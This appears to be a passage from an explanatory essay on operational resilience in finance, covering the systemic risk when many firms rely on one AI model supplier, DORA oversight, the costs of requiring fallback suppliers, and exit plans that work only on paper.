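A firm has little reason to count the harm its failure does to others, so financial supervisors don't leave this planning to firms. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* states that firms should consider effects beyond their own commercial interests when identifying important services. The requirement to protect policyholders also partly answers the earlier objection that an institution could pass a recovery test by shifting its losses onto outsiders.

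Shared suppliers make the problem worse. Suppose ten claims offices each have a 10% chance of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten offices fail is one in ten billion. If all ten use one model and the fault lies in the model, the chance is 10%. On average one office fails in either case, but when only one fails, the other nine can take on its customers.

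This danger remains even if each office has a sound plan. Suppose all ten offices have chosen the same second supplier, which has spare capacity for three of them. Each office could pass a drill on its own, but seven would have no supplier if the first one failed. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a few AI suppliers could threaten the wider system if firms could not move quickly to others.

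Only someone who can see all the plans can find such a clash. DORA provides for this with an Oversight Framework for critical ICT suppliers to the financial sector (copy of the regulation held by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Supervisors could likewise count how many firms' exit plans name the same fallback.

### What the rules cost

A rule that requires a fallback, and so forces the claims office to choose B over A, costs the office money if the probability of a fault is below the break-even point of 10.3%. The rule still benefits society if it prevents enough harm to outsiders. The last column shows how much more harm, in millions, a fault would have to do to them under A than under B for this to be the case.

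| Probability of a fault | Expected value the office gives up | Extra harm to outsiders that would justify the rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 13.55 | 1,355 |
| 5% | 7.75 | 155 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5 |

A firm can apply the impact-tolerance test without knowing how likely a fault is, but a regulator needs some idea of that likelihood to judge whether the test is worth its cost. Harm to outsiders of 1,355 million is implausible for a small office with few customers, but it may be plausible for ten large insurers that share one model. This is a reason to apply the strictest rules where many people depend on the same supplier.

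The ban on switching charges could also lead suppliers to offer smaller initial discounts. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, a buyer facing a switching cost of 4 pays 6 in the first period and 14 in the second. If the ban cut that cost to 3, competing suppliers would charge 7 and then 13, so the buyer would still pay 20 in total. The ban would mainly help buyers who had overlooked the cost of leaving, or whose suppliers had never given them a matching discount.

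### Plans that exist only on paper

A firm can also meet the rules on paper without being able to leave a provider. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* reports a claim by Copla that most financial institutions think a contract with termination rights and a notice period satisfies their exit duties. Copla sells compliance services, so its claim is weak evidence of how common the mistake is. But a right to leave doesn't ensure that a firm can. The Pentagon had full authority to order the removal of Claude and apparently still missed its 180-day deadline.

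The way the rules are written may encourage plans that work only on paper. DORA's detailed standards call for one exit plan per contract, according to Orbiq, which offers a free template for firms to fill in. The claims office might write one plan for its AI supplier and another for its cloud provider, each assuming that the other company is still working. If the AI supplier runs its model on that same cloud, a single cloud failure would defeat both plans.

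UK firms may test their plans with paper-based assessments, simulations or tests on live systems. Live tests provide the best evidence, but the Prudential Regulation Authority also says testing should not pose a material risk of disruption. The claims office could get good evidence while limiting that risk by restricting each drill to one type of claim. Its supervisor could then ask when the last drill took place, how many claims staff settled and how long they took, since these details are harder to invent than a plan.
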